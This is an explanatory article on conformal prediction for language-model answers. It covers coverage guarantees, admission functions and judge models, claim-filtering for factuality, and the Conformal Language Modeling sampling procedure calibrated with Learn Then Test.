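# Conformal prediction sets for language-model answers, scored by likelihood or by a judge model

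## How conformal prediction works and what changes when the output is text

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers with a stated error rate. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, a 2024 survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that reads a clinical report and names a disease. With conformal prediction, the classifier returns a list of diseases instead of just one, and the list is usually short for easy reports and longer for hard ones. The true disease is missing from the list for at most, say, one report in ten. The method treats the model as a black box and assumes very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed the first versions in the late 1990s. Split conformal prediction, the variant that most people now use, followed in 2002.

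Conformal prediction could be useful for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because it could provide a short list of answers that contains a good one nine times in ten. These models produce fluent text that contains mistakes, and their own probabilities are a poor guide to where the mistakes are. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found models overconfident even when wrong. However, conformal prediction was developed for problems where someone can list every possible answer in advance, which is not possible with free-form text. Only some of the theory carries over unchanged, so the original procedure comes first, in some detail.

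### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Besides the trained model, the procedure needs a calibration set: n examples with known correct answers that played no part in training. It also needs a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly an answer fits its input, where lower is better. For a classifier a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label, so a label with probability 0.95 scores 0.05. Finally the user picks a target error rate, written α (alpha), which is the share of cases on which the user accepts that the set will fail. Then:

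1. Compute the score of the correct answer on each of the n calibration examples.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new input, score every possible label and keep each one that scores no worse than the threshold. The labels kept form the prediction set.

Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and α is 0.1. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.17. For a report where the model gives 0.60 to pneumonia, 0.25 to bronchitis and the remaining 0.15 to other diseases, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. It would contain only one disease if the model gave that disease 0.97. Calibration happens once, and the same threshold applies to every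 later report.

### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains its target, here the correct label. By the central theorem, coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any sample size if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those are not independent.

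Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) set out the proof, which works by counting ranks, in their tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The correct answer to the new example has a score, though it is still unknown, and the answer enters the prediction set exactly when that score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. If the examples are exchangeable and the same scoring rule is used for all of them, the scores are exchangeable too. With no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when it is ranked with the n calibration scores. The correct answer is included when its score takes one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α. In the example, the correct answer is included for 90 of the 100 equally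 likely places, so coverage is exactly 90%.

The coverage guarantee depends on the "+ 1" in the formula. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score. A new score has 101 possible places in the ranking, and the first 91 fall within the threshold, so coverage is 90.1%. Using the 90th smallest score, which covers 90% of the calibration data, would reduce coverage to 89.1%. Rounding up can raise coverage above the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

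Ties between scores can push coverage further above 1 − α. In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) bound the excess by 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Coverage is still at least 1 − α. Ties hardly matter for a classifier with finely graded probabilities, but they can matter for language models, because some scores count how many of, say, ten sampled answers agree and so take only a handful of values.

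Choosing the scoring rule after looking at the calibration set can break the guarantee. In one of the textbook's exercises, someone calibrates two models and keeps whichever made smaller errors on the calibration data. This favours the model that happened to do well on those examples. The new example played no part in the choice, so its score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores. Tuning the scoring rule on separate data avoids this problem.

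A very small calibration set can have too few scores to give a finite threshold. With n = 8 and α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The convention is to set the threshold to infinity, so the prediction set always covers the correct label but is useless because it includes every other label too. This happens whenever α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), so an error rate of 10% needs at least 9 calibration examples and an error rate of 1% needs at least 99.

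### What a bad score costs

The ranking argument assumes only exchangeability, so coverage holds even if the score is pure noise. In that case, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the sets contain a random selection of labels, large enough to include the right one as often as promised. With a hundred possible labels and α = 0.1, each set would contain about ninety labels. A better score puts correct answers near the bottom of the ranking and wrong ones near the top, which makes the sets smaller.

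The choice of score also affects how errors are distributed across inputs. Scoring each label by one minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but these sets tend to miss the correct label too often on hard groups of inputs and too rarely on easy ones. Another score is the total probability of all labels from the most likely down to the one in question. It gives somewhat larger sets but spreads the errors more evenly.

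A coverage figure near 90% is therefore weak evidence for any particular scoring method, since every method that follows the conformal procedure on exchangeable data will produce one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a procedure can reach its coverage trivially by returning every label. Once methods reach the target coverage, the size of their sets is the number to compare.

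### What the 90% averages over

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over both inputs and possible calibration sets. A user has one calibration set and considers one input at a time, and coverage for that calibration set or that input can be lower than the average.

Coverage depends partly on which calibration set is drawn. A hospital that happened to draw 99 unusually easy reports will get a threshold that is too strict, and its sets will miss more than 10% of the time for as long as it keeps that threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, analysed the size of this effect. When the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the coverage achieved by a given calibration set has a known distribution. For n = 99 and α = 0.1 it is Beta(90, 10), the distribution of the 90th smallest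 of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.9, as the theorem requires, and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6 calibration sets in 100 lead to a true coverage below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and that the lower tail gives the frequency of calibration sets with low coverage.

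Coverage varies less from one calibration set to another as the sets get larger, but the improvement is slow. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, for which coverage typically lies between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%. A user can also guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a smaller α. By a simple bound in Vovk's paper, which he calls somewhat crude, setting α to about 0.061 with 1,000 examples keeps the true error rate at or below 10% for at least 95% of possible calibration sets. This bound requires the examples to be independent, whereas the marginal theorem requires only exchangeability.

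Averaging over inputs is the more serious problem for anyone asking a single question. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A procedure that always covers group A and never covers group B still has 90% marginal coverage. People asking a single question would like per-prompt coverage, which is a 90% guarantee for each individual input.

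No procedure can guarantee 90% coverage at every single input, whatever the distribution of the data, and still give informative prediction sets. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) credits this result to Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If a procedure had such a guarantee, it would still apply after we changed the distribution very slightly, so that one chosen input appeared once in a billion times and always had an absurd label. The procedure would then have to include that label at that input at least 90% of the time. But calibration data from the altered distribution are practically indistinguishable from the original data, so the procedure would have to do the same under the original distribution. The same argument applies to every label, so the set at that input would contain each possible answer with a probability of at least 90%.

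Strictly speaking, the theorem covers inputs that never recur exactly, such as points on a continuous scale, and a prompt is a string of characters that could recur. One could therefore calibrate separately for each distinct prompt, but this helps little because a prompt that is not in the calibration set has no scores of its own, so its threshold is infinite. A coarser version does work, in which the user divides the inputs into a few groups beforehand, for instance by subject, and computes a threshold for each. Coverage of 1 − α then holds within every group, but the calibration set must be large enough to include sufficient examples from each.

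### From labels to text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the beginning of a response, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The token likelihood of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a likelihood of 0.36. Quach and colleagues mention the negative logarithm of this product as a practical nonconformity score, which extends the classifier's score above to text. Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by another factor below one, so long answers score worse unless one averages over tokens. The score also measures how probable a particular wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true.

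Step 3 of the recipe requires a score for every possible answer, which is difficult when the output is text. Even single tokens are awkward to handle. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes vocabularies in which thousands of tokens each have a probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand, so a valid prediction set can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens. Scoring every possible whole answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of twenty tokens.

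To sample a response, the computer draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, computes the probabilities for the next position and draws again, until it draws an end-of-text marker. Sampling again with the same prompt gives more responses, some identical to the first, some reworded and some contradicting it. These responses form a finite candidate set. In most work on language models, the prediction set consists of the candidates that the calibrated rule keeps.

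An infinite threshold no longer guarantees that the set contains the right answer when the answers are a sample instead of the full list. With eight calibration examples, the disease classifier had an infinite threshold, so it returned every disease and could not miss. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026), an infinite threshold returns every group of answers in the sample. The right answer may be in none of these groups, in which case no threshold can include it.

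Step 1 is also difficult because it depends on having a single correct answer whose score one can look up. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may answer "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney". All three are right, but their likelihoods differ widely. Sometimes several answers with different meanings are right. Azizi's example is the capital of South Africa, which has three, one for each branch of government. A small change of wording can also reverse the meaning, such as adding or removing "no" before a finding in a radiology report. Comparing strings letter by letter therefore doesn't work, and someone has to supply a rule, called the admission function, that says which responses are acceptable. Many methods also group candidate responses with the same meaning into semantic clusters and calibrate on the clusters instead of individual wordings.

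Whether exchangeability is realistic for text depends on the unit of calibration. Campos and colleagues call it unrealistic in many language applications because most generation methods condition each step on what came before. The objection applies when the units are single tokens. If the unit is a prompt together with all the responses sampled for it, the tokens inside may depend on one another freely. The prompts must still be exchangeable, and they no longer are when users start asking about things that the calibration prompts did not resemble.

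*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, distinguishes models that expose their probabilities from commercial services that return only text. When only text is available, the score has to come from the text itself. One option is to measure agreement by sampling many responses and treating an answer as doubtful if few of the others share its meaning.

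Another option is a judge model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and either rates the response or labels it correct or incorrect. It may be a different model from the one that wrote the response. When the judge's rating is used as the nonconformity score, the ranking argument still applies, so a poor judge makes the sets large but not invalid. When the judge labels the calibration responses, the coverage guarantee applies to answers the judge would accept, some of which may be wrong.

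## What the proofs promise about a set of free-form answers

Comparing labels is enough to check whether a classifier's prediction set contains the true label. With free text, the meaning of coverage depends on the admission function, which returns 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for tasks with more than one right answer, and Quach and colleagues adopted it for language models. Most admission functions compare the response with a reference answer written by a person.

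### Common admission functions

Take the question "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?", with the reference answer "Hodgenville, Kentucky". Suppose a model produces five responses:

- A: "Hodgenville, Kentucky"
- B: "He was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky"
- C: "Kentucky"
- D: "Louisville, Kentucky"
- E: "Springfield, Illinois"

A and B are right, C is true but vague, and D and E are wrong.

The strictest common rule is exact match after normalisation, which ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires identical strings. Quach and colleagues use it for trivia questions. Here the rule accepts only A.

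Other rules measure overlap with the reference text. The standard measure ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, then takes the harmonic mean of its share of the response and its share of the reference. A scores 1, C scores 0.67, and B and D both score 0.5, so the wrong city ties with a right answer and the vague answer scores higher than both. Quach and colleagues use overlap for longer texts, accepting a news summary if it scores at least 0.35 against a human summary, a cut-off they chose by checking examples by hand.

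Entailment rules compare the meanings of the response and the reference. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Mutual entailment requires the response and the reference to entail each other, so A and B pass. C fails because someone born in Kentucky need not have been born in Hodgenville. A one-way rule, which requires only that the reference entail the response, also accepts C.

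A fourth kind of rule uses a model that rates the similarity of two sentences. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a response if its similarity to the reference exceeds a cut-off, and tests cut-offs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The cut-off affects which error rates are achievable.

Finally, a judge model can read the question, the reference and the response and return a verdict. Whether C passes then depends on the judge's instructions, and judges make mistakes. Some fields have their own rules. For chest X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues use a separate model to extract 14 clinical labels from each report, and accept a generated report only if all 14 match those from the radiologist's report.

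### Four promises about the same five answers

Researchers use "coverage" for several properties of a set of responses. It can mean that the set contains the reference answer, at least one acceptable answer, or the right semantic cluster. A reader may also take it to mean that every response in the set is acceptable. In the Lincoln example, grouping by meaning gives four clusters, with A and B together and C, D and E each on their own. The table shows which properties hold for five possible prediction sets, counting a cluster as present if the set contains any of its members.

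| Prediction set | Contains the reference | Contains an acceptable answer | Contains the right cluster | Every member is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, D | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | if the rule accepts C | no | if the rule accepts C |
| A, B, C, D, E | yes | yes | yes | no |
| empty | no | no | no | yes |

In classification, each input has one correct label, and the classical theorem guarantees that the set contains it with probability at least 1 − α. For text, where several answers may be acceptable, the usual theorems guarantee that the set contains at least one of them with that probability. Fisch and colleagues needed only one change to the calibration step. For each calibration prompt, they record the lowest nonconformity score among all the acceptable answers instead of the score of the reference. The score of the best acceptable answer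 to a new prompt is exchangeable with the recorded scores, so with probability at least 1 − α it falls within the threshold and the set contains that answer.

The reference is an acceptable answer, so the lowest score among acceptable answers is never above the reference's score. This means the threshold cannot rise and the sets cannot grow. In experiments by Fisch and colleagues on fact checking, question answering and drug discovery, sets were up to 4.6 times smaller by a measure that averages over error rates.

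*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) gives the same construction for sampled responses. It takes the lowest score among the acceptable responses in the candidate set, or infinity if none are acceptable.

Azizi works with the third property: a fixed matching rule picks the cluster that corresponds to the reference, and the set succeeds if it includes that cluster. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) combines the second and third properties by grouping responses into units of meaning and guaranteeing at least one acceptable unit. The value of a cluster guarantee depends on how well the clusters separate right answers from wrong ones. Azizi groups responses whose numerical representations are similar enough, and a rule of this kind could put Louisville, Kentucky, together with Hodgenville, Kentucky, in which case the "right cluster"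 would contain a wrong answer.

None of these theorems guarantees the fourth property, that every response in the set is acceptable. Adding responses never makes this more likely, even when it helps the set to contain an acceptable answer. Quach and colleagues prove a guarantee of the fourth kind, but it applies to individual sentences picked out of the responses and needs its own threshold.

### A judge that scores and a judge that labels

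Every calibration response needs a nonconformity score and an admission verdict, and a judge model can supply either. The score must also be available for new prompts, which have no reference answer. The verdict is needed only during calibration, so the judge that gives it can see the reference. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compute scores from the token probabilities of the model that wrote the text and get verdicts from a different model, GPT-4o.

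A poor score makes the sets larger but doesn't weaken the coverage guarantee. In experiments by Li and colleagues, removing parts of the scoring formula one at a time and recalibrating barely changed coverage but noticeably changed the average set size.

Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the rule for accepting answers is too strict, as long as it never accepts a bad answer. Suppose exact match rejects correct paraphrases. On some calibration prompts, the lowest score among accepted answers will then be higher than it should be. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, so the sets may get larger, and they contain a truly acceptable answer at least as often as promised. The proof doesn't cover a lenient rule, because calibration then counts some sets as successes when they contain only bad answers. If the same judge both scores and labels answers, it can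 give a wrong answer a good score and then mark it correct, and the mistake won't show up in the calibration data.

### What the probability refers to

The simplest guarantee is marginal, which for language models means that it holds on average over prompts, calibration sets and the random sampling of responses. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get a right answer in the first set but not in the second.

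Quach and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form as Vovk's bound against unlucky calibration sets. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − α of future prompts. Their proof also requires independent draws. If the procedure finds no setting that qualifies, it returns none.

A third form of guarantee holds only when the candidate set contains an acceptable answer. Azizi obtains it by calibrating only on prompts whose reference answer matches a sampled cluster. The selected prompts remain exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument applies to them. If 70% of prompts have an acceptable candidate and the conditional guarantee is 90%, the guaranteed success rate over all prompts is only 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and the user cannot tell which prompts belong to the 70%. According to Azizi, ConU, a 2024 method that scores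 answers by their agreement with other samples, has this kind of guarantee because it assumes that every calibration and test prompt has a correct candidate.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, bound the probability that a single answer is correct, given that the model answers instead of saying that it doesn't know. The user can observe whether this condition holds, and the bound is closer to what most people want to know. But it is less exact than the others, because the method uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set in place of its true accuracy. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers given with this method were correct.

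### Why a member of a 90% set is not 90% likely to be right

The theorem guarantees coverage for the set as a whole and doesn't determine what share of its responses are acceptable. Suppose 100 prompts each get a set of five responses, and 90 of those sets contain exactly one acceptable response while the other 10 contain none. Coverage is 90%, but only 90 of the 500 responses are acceptable, so a response picked at random is acceptable 18% of the time. That share could be much higher at the same coverage if most of the responses were paraphrases of one right answer.

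A 90% guarantee is an average over sets of all sizes, so sets with one answer can be right less than 90% of the time if larger sets contain a right answer more often. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions, where the model can score every option. With a 90% target, a Qwen model's one-option sets were right for 83.8% of English questions and 70.8% of Arabic ones. Rescaling the model's probabilities before calibration raised these figures to 86.7% and 78.1%, still below the target. Sets that listed every option always contained the right answer, which raised the average.

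The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply to how the responses in a set are ranked. A response enters the set because its score is within the threshold, and wrong responses can have better scores than right ones. Suppose the threshold in the Lincoln example is 0.6 and the scores are 0.2 for D, 0.3 for A, 0.4 for C, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for E. The set is then D, A, C and B. It contains a right answer, but the response with the best score is D, Louisville, which is wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a user who wants one answer can always take the highest-rated member. That is sensible, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that this member is right.

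### Conformal factuality: removing claims from one response

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) argues that sets of responses are difficult to interpret and act on. Its alternative, conformal factuality, returns a single response with the doubtful claims removed. In the paper's implementation, GPT-4 writes a response and splits it into separate claims. Each claim gets a confidence score, such as the number of times it appears in five other responses to the same prompt. The procedure deletes claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a new text.

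Annotators first mark which claims in the calibration responses are right. Removing the claims that score below the threshold makes a response fully correct once the threshold is above its highest-scoring false claim. The procedure records this level for each response and picks the threshold from these levels with the same rank formula as split conformal prediction. By the usual ranking argument, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in a new response is right. This is the fourth property from the table, applied to the claims in one response.

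Mohri and Hashimoto use entailment to link each response to a prediction set, which contains all the statements that entail the response. The response is correct exactly when this set contains the reference answer. A vaguer response has a larger set. In their example, which asks where Lincoln was born, the method falls back on a vague answer such as "Kentucky".

On short biographies, the share of GPT-4 responses with no false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, while around half of the claims remained. These results come from 50 prompts per dataset. When half of the prompts were used for calibration and half for testing, measured factuality varied across random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test sets were small.

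An empty response satisfies the guarantee, as the last row of the table suggests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the method on models that answer from reference documents in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* and found that demanding high factuality often left responses with little or no content. They recommend also reporting how many responses are non-empty and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

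Several later methods change what the guarantee covers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still requires every remaining claim to be supported, but applies this to questions that draw on several documents. *IntroConformal* (2026), which deals with descriptions of images, instead bounds the expected share of unsupported claims. This condition is weaker because a response with one false claim in ten has an error of 0.1 instead of counting as a complete failure. Reasoning tasks need a stricter condition, since a correct step makes little sense once the step it depends on has been removed. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which maps the dependencies between claims and requires the remaining claims to hold together logically. This method requires the true dependencies, which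 may be unavailable in practice.

The other main complaint is about the single threshold. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) argues that it can remove a lot of true information. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold on questions about inventions and landmarks together. The overall rate of fully correct responses was on target, but the rate was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. Dividing the scores by a level predicted from the prompt brought both groups closer to the target.

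Li and colleagues defend sets of responses by arguing that deletion can leave an answer too vague to use. Deletion also cannot add a correct answer that the model would have given on another attempt. On the Lincoln question, deleting "Louisville" from D leaves "Kentucky", whereas a set could include A. The set is more useful to someone who can check four answers, for instance by looking up a town, but the filtered response is better for someone who will read one text and act on it, if enough of the response remains.

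### Several right answers, and answers that are better or worse

Fisch and colleagues treat the reference as one draw from a larger collection of acceptable answers. Their example is the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. The encyclopedia articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on a 2019 film about the mission each support the claim, but a dataset may list only one of them. An admission function that recognises all three avoids penalising a set for containing a supporting article that the dataset doesn't list.

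Rules that compare a response with one reference often fail to accept other correct answers. If the reference for the capital of South Africa is Pretoria, a matching rule will probably reject Cape Town, although it is one of the three capitals. The result on strict rules implies that such rejections make the sets larger without breaking the guarantee. Azizi's cluster guarantee can fail, however, because a set containing only Cape Town counts as a miss even though a person might be satisfied with it.

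A guarantee of one acceptable answer is not enough for someone who wants all three capitals. Campos and colleagues describe conformal risk control, which bounds an expected loss instead of a probability of failure, as long as the loss never increases when the set grows. Here the loss could be the share of correct answers missing from the set.

Advice and creative writing may have no reference answer, and their acceptability is a matter of degree. The usual theorems require a yes-or-no judgement, so someone has to choose a cut-off, such as a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 90%, the set contains a response that this rater would give at least a 4. Changing the rater or the cut-off changes the guarantee, even if its name stays the same. Work on factual accuracy also involves such choices. When Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims, they counted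 subjective ones as acceptable, so a response full of opinions could pass as fully correct.

Quach and colleagues think that real users, or a majority vote of annotators with clear guidelines, judge acceptability most reliably. These two methods can disagree. If six readers in ten like a poem, a majority vote accepts it every time, while a randomly chosen reader accepts it 60% of the time. Their framework allows a random admission function, so the guarantee can average over readers as well as prompts, but it then gives little assurance to a reader with unusual tastes.

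Conformal risk control could avoid the cut-off by using the gap between the top mark and the best mark in the set as the loss. Adding answers to the set never widens this gap, so the theory applies and bounds the average shortfall in quality. The bound would still depend on who gives the marks. Xu and colleagues object that an admissibility rule may let through incomplete or misleading responses. This matters especially for advice, where a response can be entirely true and still leave out the one warning that a particular person needed.

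## Proven procedures for deciding when to stop sampling

A prediction set can contain an acceptable answer only if the model has produced one. Drawing more responses makes that more likely, but each response takes computing time and may give the reader another answer to check. The number needed might range from one for an easy question to twenty for a hard one. In Conformal Language Modeling (CLM), Quach and colleagues calibrate a rule for when to stop sampling and two rules for discarding poor or repetitive responses. Two later methods, SCOPE-Gen and Generative Prediction Sets, reduce the work needed for calibration and let the procedure give up on individual prompts.

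### A toy stopping rule

Quach and colleagues introduce the idea with a simple case. Suppose each response to a prompt is acceptable with the same known probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k responses are all unacceptable is then (1 − p)^k. Keeping that chance at or below the target error rate α (ε in their paper) requires k = ⌈log α / log(1 − p)⌉ responses. If p is 0.3 and α is 0.1, the rule draws seven responses, because the chance that all are unacceptable is 11.8% with six and 8.2% with seven. With the same α, a prompt with p = 0.05 would need 45.

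Nobody knows p for a new prompt, and using the average over many prompts makes the rule stop too early. Suppose a model gives acceptable responses 60% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. The average is still 0.3, but seven responses include an acceptable one for just under half of the prompts, not 90%. The error always goes in this direction when p varies, because the extra failures on hard prompts outnumber the failures avoided on easy ones.

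### Sampling with three thresholds

CLM replaces the known probability with scores that a computer can calculate. Responses arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. If its quality score is too low, reject it and draw another.
2. If it is too similar to a response already in the prediction set, reject it and draw another.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set and calculate a confidence score for the whole set. Stop if that score is high enough, and draw another response if not.

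Sampling also stops at a fixed cap, which was 20 responses in the experiments. Each step has its own function and its own threshold:

| Function | Version used in the experiments | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of one response | Token likelihood, adjusted for length | Minimum quality |
| Similarity of two responses | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Maximum similarity |
| Confidence in the set | Number of responses, best quality score, or sum of quality scores | Minimum confidence |

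The length adjustment reduces the penalty that long answers get from likelihood scoring. It divides the logarithm of the likelihood by ((5 + number of tokens)/6)^0.6. For a seven-token response the divisor is about 1.5, which turns a likelihood of 0.1 into a score of 0.22. The proof holds for any other functions, such as a judge model's rating as the quality function, as long as nobody tunes them on the calibration set.

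This example uses the Lincoln question again, with a minimum quality of 0.1, a maximum similarity of 0.7 and a minimum confidence of 1.0 for the sum of the quality scores. The first response, "Louisville, Kentucky", has a quality of 0.35 and enters the set. The second, "Springfield, Illinois", scores 0.05, so the procedure rejects it. "Hodgenville, Kentucky" scores 0.40 and has an overlap of 0.5 with the Louisville answer, so it enters the set and raises the sum to 0.75. The procedure then rejects a second "Louisville, Kentucky" as a duplicate. The fifth response, "Kentucky", scores 0.30 and enters the set because its overlap with each of the other two is 0.67, just under the limit. The sum is now 1.05, so sampling stops with three responses in the set.

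With a stricter similarity limit of 0.4, the procedure would have rejected the correct answer, "Hodgenville, Kentucky", because it shares a word with the wrong answer that came first. The rejection rules make sets smaller but can also remove correct answers, so all three thresholds need to be calibrated together.

### Calibration by Learn Then Test

Split conformal prediction can't set the three thresholds together, because it needs a single threshold that runs from strict to lenient, and combinations of three thresholds have no such order. Relaxing one can even raise the failure rate. For example, a looser similarity limit admits more responses, so the sum of their scores reaches the stopping threshold sooner, perhaps before an acceptable response has appeared.

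Quach and colleagues therefore use a framework from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which treats calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The framework can control any risk, which Angelopoulos and Bates define as the average of a loss over new examples. In CLM the loss is 1 if the prediction set contains no acceptable response and 0 if it contains one, so the risk is simply the failure rate. Calibration then works as follows:

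1. List a finite number of settings. Ten values for each threshold give 1,000 combinations.
2. For each setting, state the null hypothesis that its true failure rate exceeds α.
3. Run the setting on the n calibration prompts and count the failures. The p-value is the probability of getting that many failures or fewer if the true failure rate were exactly α, which comes from the binomial distribution.
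4. Approve the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a setting fails on 28 of 200 calibration prompts. If the true failure rate were 20%, we would expect 40 failures, and the probability of 28 or fewer would be about 0.02. If this is the only setting under test, and the user accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad one (δ = 0.05), the setting passes. Under the same conditions, a setting passes with 30 or fewer failures.

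Ordinary split conformal calibration with one threshold would allow 39 failures on the same 200 prompts. That limit is higher because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, rather than with 95% confidence for the calibration set in use.

If all 1,000 settings were slightly worse than the target, about 50 of them could still pass a 5% test by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing δ by the number of tests. Each p-value must then be at most 0.00005, and the setting with 28 failures is no longer close to passing. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring settings behave almost identically, so their tests are far from independent.

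Fixed sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni penalty. It orders the settings in advance from most to least promising, then tests each at the full 5% level until one fails. To approve any bad setting, the procedure must first approve the earliest bad one, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found this much more powerful than Bonferroni in their experiments. The order must not come from the data used for the tests, so CLM sets aside part of the calibration data to find it. It uses that part to drop every setting that another beats on both failure rate and efficiency, then sorts the rest by how likely they look to pass.

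The guarantee covers all approved settings at once, so a user may choose among them after looking at the calibration results. Choosing between two calibrated models this way would normally break the ranking argument, but here the tests already account for the choice. CLM picks the setting that minimizes the equally weighted sum of the average set size and the share of responses drawn after an acceptable one had already appeared.

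Sometimes no setting passes, either because the calibration set is too small or because the model can't meet the target. If sampling is capped at 20 attempts and the model produces no acceptable response for 15% of prompts, no choice of thresholds can bring the failure rate below 15%. Raising the cap helps only if the model would eventually produce an acceptable response. If the target failure rate α is higher than the error rate of a single response, one response is enough and there is nothing to calibrate.

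### X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested CLM on three tasks, using the admission functions described earlier and models that were small even by the standards of 2023:

- **Chest X-ray reports.** An image encoder joined to GPT-2 small wrote the reports. All 14 clinical labels had to match.
- **News summaries.** A fine-tuned T5 model with about 3 billion parameters wrote summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The rule was word overlap with a human summary.
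- **TriviaQA.** LLaMA-13B answered trivia questions after seeing 32 examples. The rule was exact match.

Each task had 100 trials. Each trial split the data at random into 10% for ordering the settings, 20% for the tests and 70% for measuring the results. The tests therefore used roughly 1,500 to 3,100 prompts, many more than most users would have.

The average failure rate never exceeded the target in any task, and for the variants that use likelihoods it was only slightly below. The small gap shows that the statistical bounds are only slightly conservative. Staying within the target is a useful check on the code, but correct code could hardly have failed it, because random splits of one dataset satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction and the same admission function labels both the calibration and the test responses. Quach and colleagues note that their assumption of independent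 prompts excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the previous ones, and a benchmark of separate questions cannot test that case.

The match also cannot reveal mistakes in the admission function. In one published X-ray example, sampling stopped at the third report, which put scarring in the right lung instead of the left. The admission function accepted it because the 14 labels do not distinguish left from right.

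In one news example, the overlap rule made errors in both directions. The article was about boat wreckage found off Oregon, probably from the 2011 tsunami in Japan. The human summary said that the wreckage would go to a landfill and that it contained fish normally found in Japanese waters. The rule rejected the thirteenth sampled summary, which included both facts, and accepted the nineteenth, which included neither and said that the environmental threat was small. It had also rejected the sixteenth, which said almost the same as the nineteenth. The measured failure rate is based on this rule, which is only loosely related to whether a reader would be satisfied.

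On TriviaQA, the CLM variants that stopped on the best or the summed likelihood had less than half the average set size of the variant that counted responses, averaged over the achievable targets. Much of this reduction probably came from rejection rather than the stopping rule, because the counting variant kept every response, including duplicates, and short trivia answers often repeat. When Quach and colleagues added rejection to the counting rule, its sets were about as small as those of the likelihood rules, but it still drew more responses than necessary.

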